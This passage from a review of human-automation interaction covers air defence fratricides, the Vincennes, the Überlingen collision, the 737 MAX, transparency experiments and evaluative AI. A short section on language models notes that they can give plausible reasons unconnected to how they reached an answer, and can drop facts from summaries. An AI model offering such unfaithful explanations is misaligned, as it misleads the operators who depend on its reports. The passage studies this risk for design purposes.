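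In *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) describe a Catch-22 that Bainbridge had also recognised, in which people have to catch the mistakes of a computer that an army installed to do the job better than they can. They define "positive human control" as a decision to shoot or hold fire that rests on conscious problem solving. By that standard, a person who presses the button because the icon marks a target as hostile isn't in control, even though the system can't fire without her.

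Operators had also lost skills, though automation wasn't the only possible cause. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), some of the skills officers needed to track everything in the air had atrophied because training had focused on ballistic missiles for twelve years. Bainbridge's argument about unused skills applies here, but officers might have lost some of the same skills if they had spent those years practising by hand against one kind of target.

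Hawley's analysis is plausible but weak evidence that automation bias caused either shooting. The general already suspected "absolute trust in automation" when he commissioned it, and the team set out to explain the background rather than reconstruct what each operator did. The British board listed training and firing doctrine among eight contributory factors. It concluded that a working IFF reply would have kept the Tornado from being classified as a missile, and so would have prevented the shooting regardless of the crew's habits.

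The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control and improving both IFF and information sharing between air-defence systems. However, it accepted that a heavy missile attack would require the largely automatic operation that had suited this war poorly. Crews have no time to investigate each contact when they face dozens of missiles, but they have good reason to do so when they are surrounded by friendly aircraft. The right level of automation therefore depends on conditions that can change within a day.

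### The Vincennes: accurate data, wrong picture

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft and displayed data about them. Aegis could also automate parts of an engagement, but in this case the crew interpreted the data and the captain decided to fire.

The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had worked as designed. Its recordings showed the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian IFF code. Yet crew members reported an Iranian F-14 fighter, then reported that it was descending towards the ship. The Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats at the time, and launched the missiles only about seven minutes after the airliner took off.

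The first mistake probably came from an IFF reading. An operator reported a military code, which investigators thought he had picked up from another aircraft at the airport, which civilian and military planes shared. The crew then expected an attack. Fogarty's report suggested that this expectation and stress led people to distort the data without realising it.

The display made the mistake easier because the large screens in front of the captain didn't show altitude. The crew had to read it from a small numerical display and compare successive readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. Aegis had automated the acquisition of this information very well but left the simple but vital analysis to the crew during a gun battle. The investigation recommended adding altitude to the large screens.

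The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, also watched the aircraft and judged that it wasn't a threat. Unlike the Vincennes's crew, he wasn't fighting gunboats, which suggests that the pressure they were under mattered as well as their equipment.

The Vincennes case is evidence against the simple claim that information aids preserve awareness. The captain made the decision himself and had accurate data available, but he relied on colleagues' spoken reports, some of which were wrong. Automation that classified the aircraft for him might have corrected the mistake, though the Patriot cases show that it might also have introduced one.

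### Why collision avoidance uses commands

Large airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which exchanges signals with the transponders of nearby aircraft. It displays surrounding traffic and warns the pilots when another aircraft is getting close, both of which are information automation. If the danger grows, it tells them to climb or descend, typically 15 to 35 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

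On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tu-154 passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was handling the traffic alone at two workstations. Maintenance work had switched off the visual alert that would normally have warned him of the conflict, and had disrupted his telephone lines. Germany's accident investigation bureau published its report in 2004.

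The controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tu-154 crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS commanded the Tu-154 crew to climb and the 757 crew to descend. The 757 crew obeyed, but the Tu-154 crew kept descending. The controller, whose screen didn't show TCAS commands, repeated his instruction to the Tu-154 crew and gave them the wrong position for the 757. The aircraft collided about 36 seconds after the first TCAS commands, killing all 71 people aboard.

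The investigators named two immediate causes: the controller's late and unsafe instruction, and the Tu-154 crew's decision to follow it instead of TCAS. They also found that the rules on which instruction took priority were incomplete and partly contradictory. The International Civil Aviation Organization later stated explicitly that pilots should obey TCAS even when a controller tells them to do the opposite.

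Speed is one reason to use commands here, but coordination may be an even better one. Suppose that TCAS only displayed traffic, and each crew independently had a 90% chance of choosing the better direction for its own aircraft. The chance that both would go the same way is:

(0.9 × 0.1) + (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.18

If each crew chose correctly nine times out of ten, nearly one encounter in five would still go wrong. More awareness of the traffic would help only to a limited extent, because a pilot can't see what the other pilot is about to do. The two TCAS units can coordinate their instructions, but this works only if both crews follow them.

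The choice is also simple, since the only commands are to climb or descend and pilots can practise both responses. An unnecessary climb usually does little harm compared with a collision. In the expected-cost calculation given earlier, the gain from a correct command is therefore much larger than the loss from most wrong ones.

The last condition separates TCAS from Patriot. The Patriot crew also had very little time and a well-practised response, but acting on a false alarm meant killing people on their own side. Time pressure therefore justifies a command display only when the response is fairly harmless if the alarm is false, or when the alarm is extremely reliable.

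### What accidents leave out

None of these cases has a comparison group, so investigators can't know whether a different display would have prevented the Tornado shooting, or whether the captain of the Vincennes would have accepted a computer's classification of the aircraft as an airliner. Each accident also had several causes. Removing any one of them might have prevented it, so investigators can't easily say how much each contributed.

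Successes usually go unrecorded too. The 18% figure for Patriot covers only the targets that crews fired at, so it does not show how often they caught the software's mistakes. Crews shot down two friendly aircraft that the software had mislabelled. They would have caught 98% of its mistakes if it had mislabelled 100 friendly aircraft in total, but none if it had mislabelled only those two. Similarly, when pilots obey TCAS and pass each other safely, it is often unclear whether they would otherwise have collided.

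Endsley sorted 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents from a review by Gawron, and classed 58% of them as problems of awareness or of being out of the loop. This figure doesn't show how much poor awareness raises the risk of an accident. To estimate that, researchers would also need to know how often pilots lose track of the situation on flights that end normally. The figure also can't show whether information aids would have prevented any of the accidents.

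### How real automation fails

Accidents are more useful as evidence of the ways automation can fail. Skraaning and Jamieson drew on several airline accidents in 2024 to argue that experiments model failure too simply. In the usual experiment, the automation stops or misses something for no reason the participant could discover, as when the software in Griffiths and colleagues' experiment missed six conflicts. Skraaning and Jamieson call this an elementary failure and distinguish it from two others:

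| Kind of failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary | Part of the automation itself breaks or contains an error | A program loses power |
| Systemic | Automation receives bad data, or systems interact badly | A faulty sensor triggers an unneeded action |
| Interaction breakdown | Operators can't see or follow what the automation is doing | An autopilot changes mode without making this clear |

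They list slips by people and organisations, such as inadequate training, separately.

The Boeing 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia are examples of systemic failure. As van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) explain in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, software called MCAS pushed the nose down when the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and a sensor indicated that the wing was at too steep an angle to the airflow. It repeated this for as long as those conditions held. In both crashes the sensor was wrong, so MCAS, working as programmed, responded to a stall that didn't exist.

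A person watching the sensor's signal could have worked out that the sensor was faulty, because the signal indicated a stall while the aircraft was climbing normally. But the pilots' instruments didn't show the signal, and the same fault set off many other alarms. Boeing had expected pilots to handle an MCAS failure with a standard checklist, but the pilots were already busy diagnosing the other problems. Showing them the signal might have helped, but only if they had time to look at it.

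Fifteen commentaries accompanied the taxonomy. Endsley replied that there was no evidence that people respond differently to the kinds of failure it describes. If she is right, experimenters lose little by using the simplest kind. Skraaning and Jamieson accept that this evidence is still missing and have begun testing systemic failures in a nuclear simulator. They note that none of the commentaries defended the way experiments currently model failure.

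A commentary by Kanaan and Donmez partly supports that criticism. Of the 93 failure events they could classify in research on automated driving, 82 were interaction breakdowns and 22 were elementary failures, with some apparently counted as both. Only two studies used systemic failures. Driving researchers do use a narrow range of failures, but sudden, unexplained breakdowns aren't the most common type.

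Other replies questioned what counts as an automation failure. Van Paassen and colleagues argue that operators care whether the automation does its job, so to them a broken sensor is an automation failure even if an engineer would call it something else. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* emphasizes the display and lists what pilots need to know, including the automation's current goals, its limits and whether its data are valid. This is a case for information automation that describes the automation itself, which the MAX's pilots lacked.

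In *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, Cooke wants researchers to study how the whole group of people and machines responds to automation failures. She describes an experiment by Demir and colleagues in which teams of three took photographs with a simulated drone. When a display stopped giving location information, the human members worked around this by telling each other what they knew. When a teammate they believed to be a computer misunderstood them, they could only repeat the request, and many gave up and moved on. Some assumed the mistake was their own because they thought the machine should know better.

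The teams may have coped better with the display failure because a colleague could supply the missing facts, whereas nobody could do what the computer did. That would give information aids an advantage that experiments on single operators can't detect. But the two failures differed in several ways, including how obvious they were, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Bad data, such as the Tornado's missing IFF reply or the MAX's faulty sensor reading, would have made an information aid inaccurate too. An experiment that gives operators accurate information alongside bad advice leaves out such failures and so makes information aids look safer than they would be in use. Accident records may make them look less safe than they are, because crews probably catch many failures that an accurate display lets them see, and flights that then land normally are not recorded as accidents.

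## AI advice and displays of the machine's reasoning

The 737 MAX pilots couldn't see the sensor signal that MCAS was responding to. One proposed remedy for such problems is transparency, showing operators what the automation is doing and why. Slides from the National Academies list both transparency and a lower degree of automation as solutions to the out-of-the-loop problem. Lowering the degree of automation reduces its benefits as well as the harm from failures. Transparency seems to avoid this trade-off, because operators still get the recommendation and can also see the reasons for it.

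Artificial intelligence makes it harder to show the reasons for a recommendation. Conventional conflict software follows rules that an engineer wrote and can explain, but a learned model derives its rules from examples, and often nobody can say exactly why it recommended a climb instead of a turn.

### Seeing into the machine

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) distinguishes two nearly opposite meanings of "transparent". Someone steering a robot remotely may call the controls transparent if she can forget they are there. In research on advice and supervision, transparency usually means making the machine's workings visible.

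Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed a widely used model of transparency in 2014. It has three levels, which resemble Endsley's levels of situation awareness but describe the machine:

| Level | What the display shows | Example for a recommended climb |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The machine's goal and proposed action | "Climb to 35,000 feet to resolve the conflict" |
| 2 | Its reasoning | The two converging tracks, and the delay and fuel use of a climb and a turn |
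| 3 | The expected outcome and its uncertainty | Where both aircraft will be in four minutes, and the chance that the climb will be too slow |

A level 2 display includes facts about both the traffic and the software, so a transparent recommendation is much like an information aid with a recommendation added. Designers hope operators will use the information even though they already have the answer.

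Van de Merwe and colleagues found 17 studies that compared more and less transparent automation in safety-critical work. They sorted the studies by what people had to do:

| Task | Studies | Main effects of more transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the machine's proposals | 6 | Mostly better decisions about which proposals to accept, with no change in workload |
| Supervise the machine and intervene | 5 | Mostly better performance, with some gains in awareness and reductions in workload |
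| Only watch the machine | 6 | Few consistent effects |

Transparency raised workload in only two studies. In one, people's eyes rested longer on the displays, which suggests they had more to process. In the other, participants rated their workload higher, mainly for physical demand, and the researchers thought participants might have counted the effort of reading extra text. Other studies found no change or a reduction in workload.

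The review counted how many studies found each effect but did not pool effect sizes, and some samples were as small as ten people, so its findings don't prove that transparency has no drawbacks.

There is less evidence on awareness. Nine studies measured it, but only one involved judging proposals, the task closest to taking advice. That study found better awareness when it was measured with SAGAT's questions, but not when it was measured with SART's self-ratings.

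All the studies compared different amounts of transparency, so they can't show whether a transparent recommendation is safer than an information aid. They do suggest that a designer who has decided to give recommendations should usually show the reasons too.

### When the display competes with the plant

Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested automation transparency with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator. In two experiments, they showed the crews the activity of small automatic devices, such as controllers and protection systems. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, the crews responded faster to problems, noticed more process deviations and found the work less complex.

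Situation awareness, measured with SART, improved only in the second of these experiments, in which the crews heard in spoken messages why equipment had failed as well as what had failed. A lower workload can raise SART scores by itself, but workload fell in both experiments, so the explanations may have helped the crews understand the plant.

In a third experiment, software took over the procedures for starting the plant from cold. Separate displays showed its current step, alerts, and planned and completed actions. These displays made no difference to awareness, workload or task success, and crews who had them were worse at detecting deviations and checked the system less.

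Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the crews struggled to watch both the plant and the software, and that the separate displays drew their attention. Crews without the displays had to work out what was happening from the plant's readings, which may have kept them looking at the plant. A display of the automation's activity can therefore distract operators from the process they need to understand.

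Transparency may work better when the operator's main task is to interpret the software. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues tested 34 nautical navigators with an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings (*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Task Performance*). Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency in collision avoidance affected awareness and performance but not workload.

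### Good reasons and bad advice

The most important test of a transparent recommendation is whether people reject it when it is wrong. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), 193 people chose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions. They had to weigh travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle. Hazards on the route, such as thunderstorms, could change any of these.

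An aid called the Recommender proposed one of two vehicles, and participants had up to a minute to accept it or choose the other. They also had to say whether the aid's information was accurate. Sometimes the aid left out a hazard or miscalculated its effect, but these errors didn't always make its recommendation wrong. The aid was fully correct on either 65% or 90% of missions.

All participants could see the aid's final scores for both vehicles. Half could also see which hazards it had counted and how much each had changed the scores.

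| | Less transparency | More transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct plan and judged its information correctly | 88% | 94% |
| Average time for a correct decision | 18.0 s | 13.5 s |
| Workload, from 0 to 100 | 57.6 | 53.0 |
| Rejected a wrong plan from the 90% reliable aid | 67% | 65% |

Transparency made people faster and lowered their workload slightly, but it didn't help them reject wrong plans. With the more reliable aid, participants in both groups accepted about a third of the wrong plans. This rate is imprecise because each participant saw at most twelve missions on which that aid made an error.

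The improvement on correct plans is also hard to interpret, because participants who accepted the right plan still failed the measure if they misjudged the accuracy of its information. Gegoff and colleagues say that transparency prevented people from rejecting good advice from the less reliable aid, but some of the improvement may reflect a better understanding of the calculations rather than better choices of vehicle.

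Among participants who saw the full calculation, those with the 65% reliable aid rejected 76% of wrong plans, while those with the 90% reliable aid rejected 65%. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people checked the reasoning less carefully when the aid was usually right. They didn't track eye movements, so they can't rule out that people looked at the mistake without understanding it, as some students did in the life-support experiment. The evidence that reliability made the difference is also weak, because the comparison was one-tailed and the broader test for an interaction wasn't significant.

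An error can be hard to see even when a display shows the aid's reasoning accurately. When the Recommender left a thunderstorm out of its calculation, the only sign of the mistake on the transparent display was a missing symbol. Participants had to compare the display with the map to notice it, and a display that seems to contain the whole calculation gives people little reason to make that comparison.

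### Evidence without an answer

If people accept bad recommendations even when they can see the reasons, a designer could keep the reasons and remove the recommendation. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes a similar design in which the software lets people form their own hypotheses, then gives them evidence for and against each one.

Miller argues that experts usually narrow a problem to a few likely answers by intuition and then look for evidence about each. A recommendation can fix their attention on one answer too early. The usual explanation of a recommendation gives reasons for that answer, which is little help to a doctor who suspects a different disease and wants to know what supports or contradicts her idea.

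He calls his alternative evaluative AI and intends it for important, infrequent decisions that leave time to explore. It would suit a doctor working on a difficult diagnosis better than a pilot recovering from a stall. The software could also shorten the list of possibilities, but that brings back some risk. In the artillery experiment, even a ranked list of every option misled people when the order was wrong.

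Miller illustrates the choice with two friends. One always gives an answer and defends it, while the other asks for your idea and tells you its strengths and weaknesses. When he surveyed more than 100 people at a talk, only three preferred the first friend. But preferences are a poor guide to performance. Miller describes experiments in which methods such as making people decide before seeing the advice slightly reduced their reliance on wrong answers, yet participants liked those methods least.

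*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) turned the idea into a tool and demonstrated it on skin cancer images. The tool uses a measure called the weight of evidence, which compares how likely a finding is if a hypothesis is true with how likely it is if the hypothesis is false:

weight of evidence = log [P(finding | hypothesis) / P(finding | not hypothesis)]

Suppose, with invented figures, that a certain texture appears in 60% of melanomas and 20% of harmless moles. The texture is three times as common in melanomas, so it counts as evidence for melanoma. But if only 5 of every 100 moles examined are melanomas, about 3 melanomas and 19 harmless moles will have the texture. The chance that a mole with the texture is a melanoma is then 3/22, or about 14%. A tool that describes the evidence correctly can still leave a user too worried if she forgets how rare melanoma is.

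### Evidence compared with recommendations

Experiments had tested explanations without recommendations before Miller's proposal. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) cites a 2022 experiment by Gajos and Mamykina in which people made better decisions and learned more when they saw only the explanation. This resembles the generation effect, since participants had to reach the conclusion themselves. Learning matters for operators who may later have to work without the aid, even if it makes little difference to their current accuracy.

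Other experiments that Kornowicz reviews had less consistent results. Lai and Tan found in 2019 that highlighting the relevant parts of a text made people slightly better at classifying it, and that adding recommendations helped more. In 2020, Lai and colleagues found no extra benefit from adding recommendations. Carton and colleagues used a model that was less accurate than people, and neither explanations nor recommendations helped.

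*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) tested Miller's proposal directly by asking people to classify house prices as low, medium or high. Some saw a recommendation with an explanation, some saw only the explanation, and some saw evidence for and against all three price levels. According to Kornowicz, the last group made better decisions and took no longer.

People who saw only the explanation often ignored it and went back to the basic facts about the house, apparently because connecting the evidence to each possible price took effort. Evidence for every price level was easier to use, but it misled many participants when it was strongest for the wrong price. Removing the recommendation therefore doesn't remove automation bias, because people can follow one-sided evidence much as they follow advice.

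Kornowicz ran a larger comparison in October 2024. He asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the chance that each of four individuals earned more than the median income, based on 20 characteristics such as age, education and part-time work. A simple statistical model produced the recommendations and evidence, and GPT-4o turned the evidence into text. One group worked alone. The other groups saw either a recommendation, evidence for and against a high income, both, or evidence only when they clicked for it.

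Kornowicz measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the estimate and the truth, so lower scores are better. An estimate of 80% that a person earns more than the median scores 0.04 if the person does and 0.64 if not. Always answering 50% gives 0.25.

| Help | Brier score | Time per decision | Workload, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 s | 0.264 |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 s | 0.275 |
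| Evidence | 0.185 | 56 s | 0.292 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 s | 0.270 |
| Evidence on request | 0.230 | 52 s | 0.280 |

Evidence slowed people down but didn't significantly change their workload. Accuracy didn't differ significantly in the overall test either (*p* = .154 after correction for multiple tests). Average accuracy was worst with evidence on request, the version closest to Miller's idea.

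The case for recommendations may be even stronger than the table suggests. In a new calculation from the reported averages, the gap between recommendations and evidence on request is 0.47 standard deviations. A simple test of those two groups gives a *p* value of about .002, or .02 after multiplying by ten for the ten possible pairs of groups. Kornowicz's test used ranks, which give less weight to very bad estimates, so a few participants who were confidently wrong could explain why the two results differ. The gap is a reason for caution about evidence on request, but not a firm result.

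About 63% of the people who could request evidence looked at both sides every time. The rest sometimes decided without seeing all of it, so the group's poor results partly reflect users who did not always use an optional information aid.

The experiment didn't measure situation awareness, but participants did explain in writing how they had made their decisions. Of those who worked alone, 92% mentioned at least one characteristic of the people they were judging, compared with 66% of those given recommendations and 59% of those given evidence. If evidence kept people more engaged with the facts than recommendations did, the evidence group should have had the higher percentage of the two. Written recollections are a crude measure, though, because someone who writes "I weighed the arguments" may have considered several characteristics without naming them.

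This was also a hard test for Miller's proposal. Participants weren't experts and made only four decisions. The model classified 15 of the 20 cases correctly, and 44% of the people who worked alone had better Brier scores than the model. Each case had only two possible answers, so evidence against one was evidence for the other, and people had no real set of hypotheses to explore. The same kind of help might be more useful to a doctor comparing five diseases.

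Estimating a house price or an income is a diagnosis rather than a choice of action, so these experiments compare two forms of information analysis, a conclusion and the evidence behind it. They suggest that the evidence isn't reliably better for accuracy than the conclusion. They don't test the step from diagnosis to action.

### Language models and missing facts

Some guidance on AI tools already assumes that the older findings carry over. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) sets out criteria for organisations deciding how to use AI. It states that automating information acquisition, and sometimes analysis, can improve awareness, while automating decisions reduces it. But in one of the studies it cites, Endsley and Kaber's 1999 experiment, awareness rose when the computer selected the option.

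Their framework also puts information and recommendations in the same category, "augmentation", as long as a person makes the final decision. This makes it a poor guide to choosing between the two, but it does fit how people use language models. A controller could ask the same system which aircraft are converging and then what to do about them. The system would be an information aid for the first question and a decision aid for the second, so the designer no longer fully controls which kind of help the operator gets.

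A language model's summary of a situation is information automation, but its omissions can be harder to notice than those of older displays. When a radar display has no altitude for an aircraft, the controller may notice the blank space beside the symbol, whereas a written summary that leaves out the altitude still reads smoothly. Older aids can also hide omissions, as when conflict-detection software fails to highlight a conflicting pair of aircraft, but the display usually still shows both aircraft.

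Suppose a controller starts her shift with a log of 30 entries, and a language model summarizes it in eight sentences. The summary leaves out the entry about one aircraft's unreliable radio. Every sentence in the summary is true, so she could check all eight against the log and still not notice the omission.

The time needed to check a summary depends on the kind of error. In an invented example, reading a full log takes six minutes, reading its summary takes one, and checking the summary's sentences takes just over one more. A reader can then look for false statements in a little over two minutes. To look for omissions she has to read the log as well as the summary, which takes seven minutes, longer than reading the log alone. The problem is general, because a summary saves time by leaving things out, and a reader who sees only the summary can't tell what is missing.

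Summaries can also change how certain a fact sounds. "The pilot may be unable to climb" could become "the pilot can't climb", or the summary could omit the warning because the model classified it as minor. That classification is a judgement about what the controller might need to do. A summary that mentions the airspace above an aircraft but not the storm beside it can steer the controller towards turning the aircraft into the storm, even if it doesn't recommend anything.

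Links from each sentence of an AI summary to the original entry would help an operator catch false statements, but not omissions. A form with a fixed space for each aircraft's altitude, fuel and radio would show omissions as blanks, but only for facts that the designer expected to matter. To catch other omissions, the operator still needs the original records and enough time to read them.

Language models pose a further difficulty for transparency because they can write a plausible reason that had little to do with how they reached their answer. In Gegoff and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the display showed the calculation that had produced the recommendation, including its mistakes. An operator who carefully checks a language model's reason may learn whether it is a good argument, but not whether the model used it or will apply it to the next case.

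### Whether better models change the choice

More accurate models should make fewer errors, which favours recommendations under the break-even rule given earlier. Gegoff and colleagues' results suggest how this could work even if people become less careful. Suppose every error by the Recommender had led to a wrong plan. Participants with more transparency accepted 24% of wrong plans from the 65% reliable aid and 35% from the 90% reliable aid. Over 100 missions, they would have accepted:

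- **65% reliable:** 35 wrong plans × 0.24 = 8.4
- **90% reliable:** 10 wrong plans × 0.35 = 3.5

People caught a smaller share of the better aid's mistakes but made fewer mistakes because of it. The actual numbers were lower than calculated, since some errors didn't affect the plan. The calculation also treats all wrong plans as equally harmful.

Better models improve information aids as well as recommendations. A model that recommends the right treatment more often probably also diagnoses the disease more accurately. If doctors with an accurate diagnosis already choose the right treatment 98% of the time, a recommendation can add little. The case for recommendations is stronger when the choice itself is difficult, for example when a commander has to match dozens of aircraft to dozens of targets within minutes.

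In that kind of planning, a model could produce 30 workable-looking options in the time a human team needs to produce two. Speed helps if the situation is changing, but the number of options is a poor measure of their quality. If each option independently has a 5% chance of a serious hidden flaw, a list of 30 has a 79% chance of including at least one flawed option (1 − 0.95³⁰). The flaw might also make an option look better. A plan that ignores the need to refuel will seem faster, so a model that ranks plans by speed may put it first. A convincing trial would have independent experts judge the plans without knowing whether a person or the model made them, and would include cases where the model is wrong.

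An accurate model also makes human review harder to justify on accuracy alone. Suppose there are two options, the model is wrong in a fraction *p* of cases, and the operator catches a fraction *c* of its errors but also rejects a fraction *s* of its correct recommendations. Her review improves accuracy only if:

*pc* > (1 − *p*)*s*

A reviewer who catches 65% of a model's errors, as participants did with the more reliable and more transparent aid, improves accuracy only if she rejects few of its correct recommendations. If the model is wrong 10% of the time, she must reject fewer than about 7% of them. If it is wrong 1% of the time, the limit falls to about 0.7%. A designer therefore can't assume that adding a person to a very accurate system makes it more accurate, though review can still be worthwhile if the errors she catches are much more serious than the ones she introduces.

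A better model doesn't guarantee better decisions by the people who use it. Kornowicz cites a 2024 study by Goh and colleagues in which people with AI help did no better than those without it, even though the AI alone outperformed the unaided group by up to 15.5 percentage points. If people often reject good answers, a better model won't help them much until they know when to rely on it.

People take time to learn how reliable an aid is. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, reanalysed three experiments in which students classified ships with an automated aid. After each ship, the students estimated the chance that the aid would be right next time. Their estimates moved towards the aid's true reliability but lagged behind when it changed, and the aid's most recent answers strongly influenced them.

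One of the learning models that Strickland and colleagues tested, the delta rule, shows how such a lag can arise. After each answer, a person moves her estimate part of the way towards what she has just seen:

new estimate = old estimate + *a* × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong, and *a* is how strongly she reacts to each outcome. Suppose *a* is 0.1 and she estimates the aid's reliability at 95% when it drops from 95% to 55%, as it did in one of the experiments. After ten more answers, her estimate will average about 69%. A larger *a* would let her adapt faster, but a single error by a good aid would also lower her estimate more.

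The students learned immediately whether each answer was right, whereas a doctor may wait months to find out or never know. Developer updates can also change an AI system, and its accuracy can fall in situations that were rare in its training data. An operator's experience with an earlier version, or with ordinary cases, may therefore be a poor guide to the current case, even if the model is more accurate on average than any aid she has used before.
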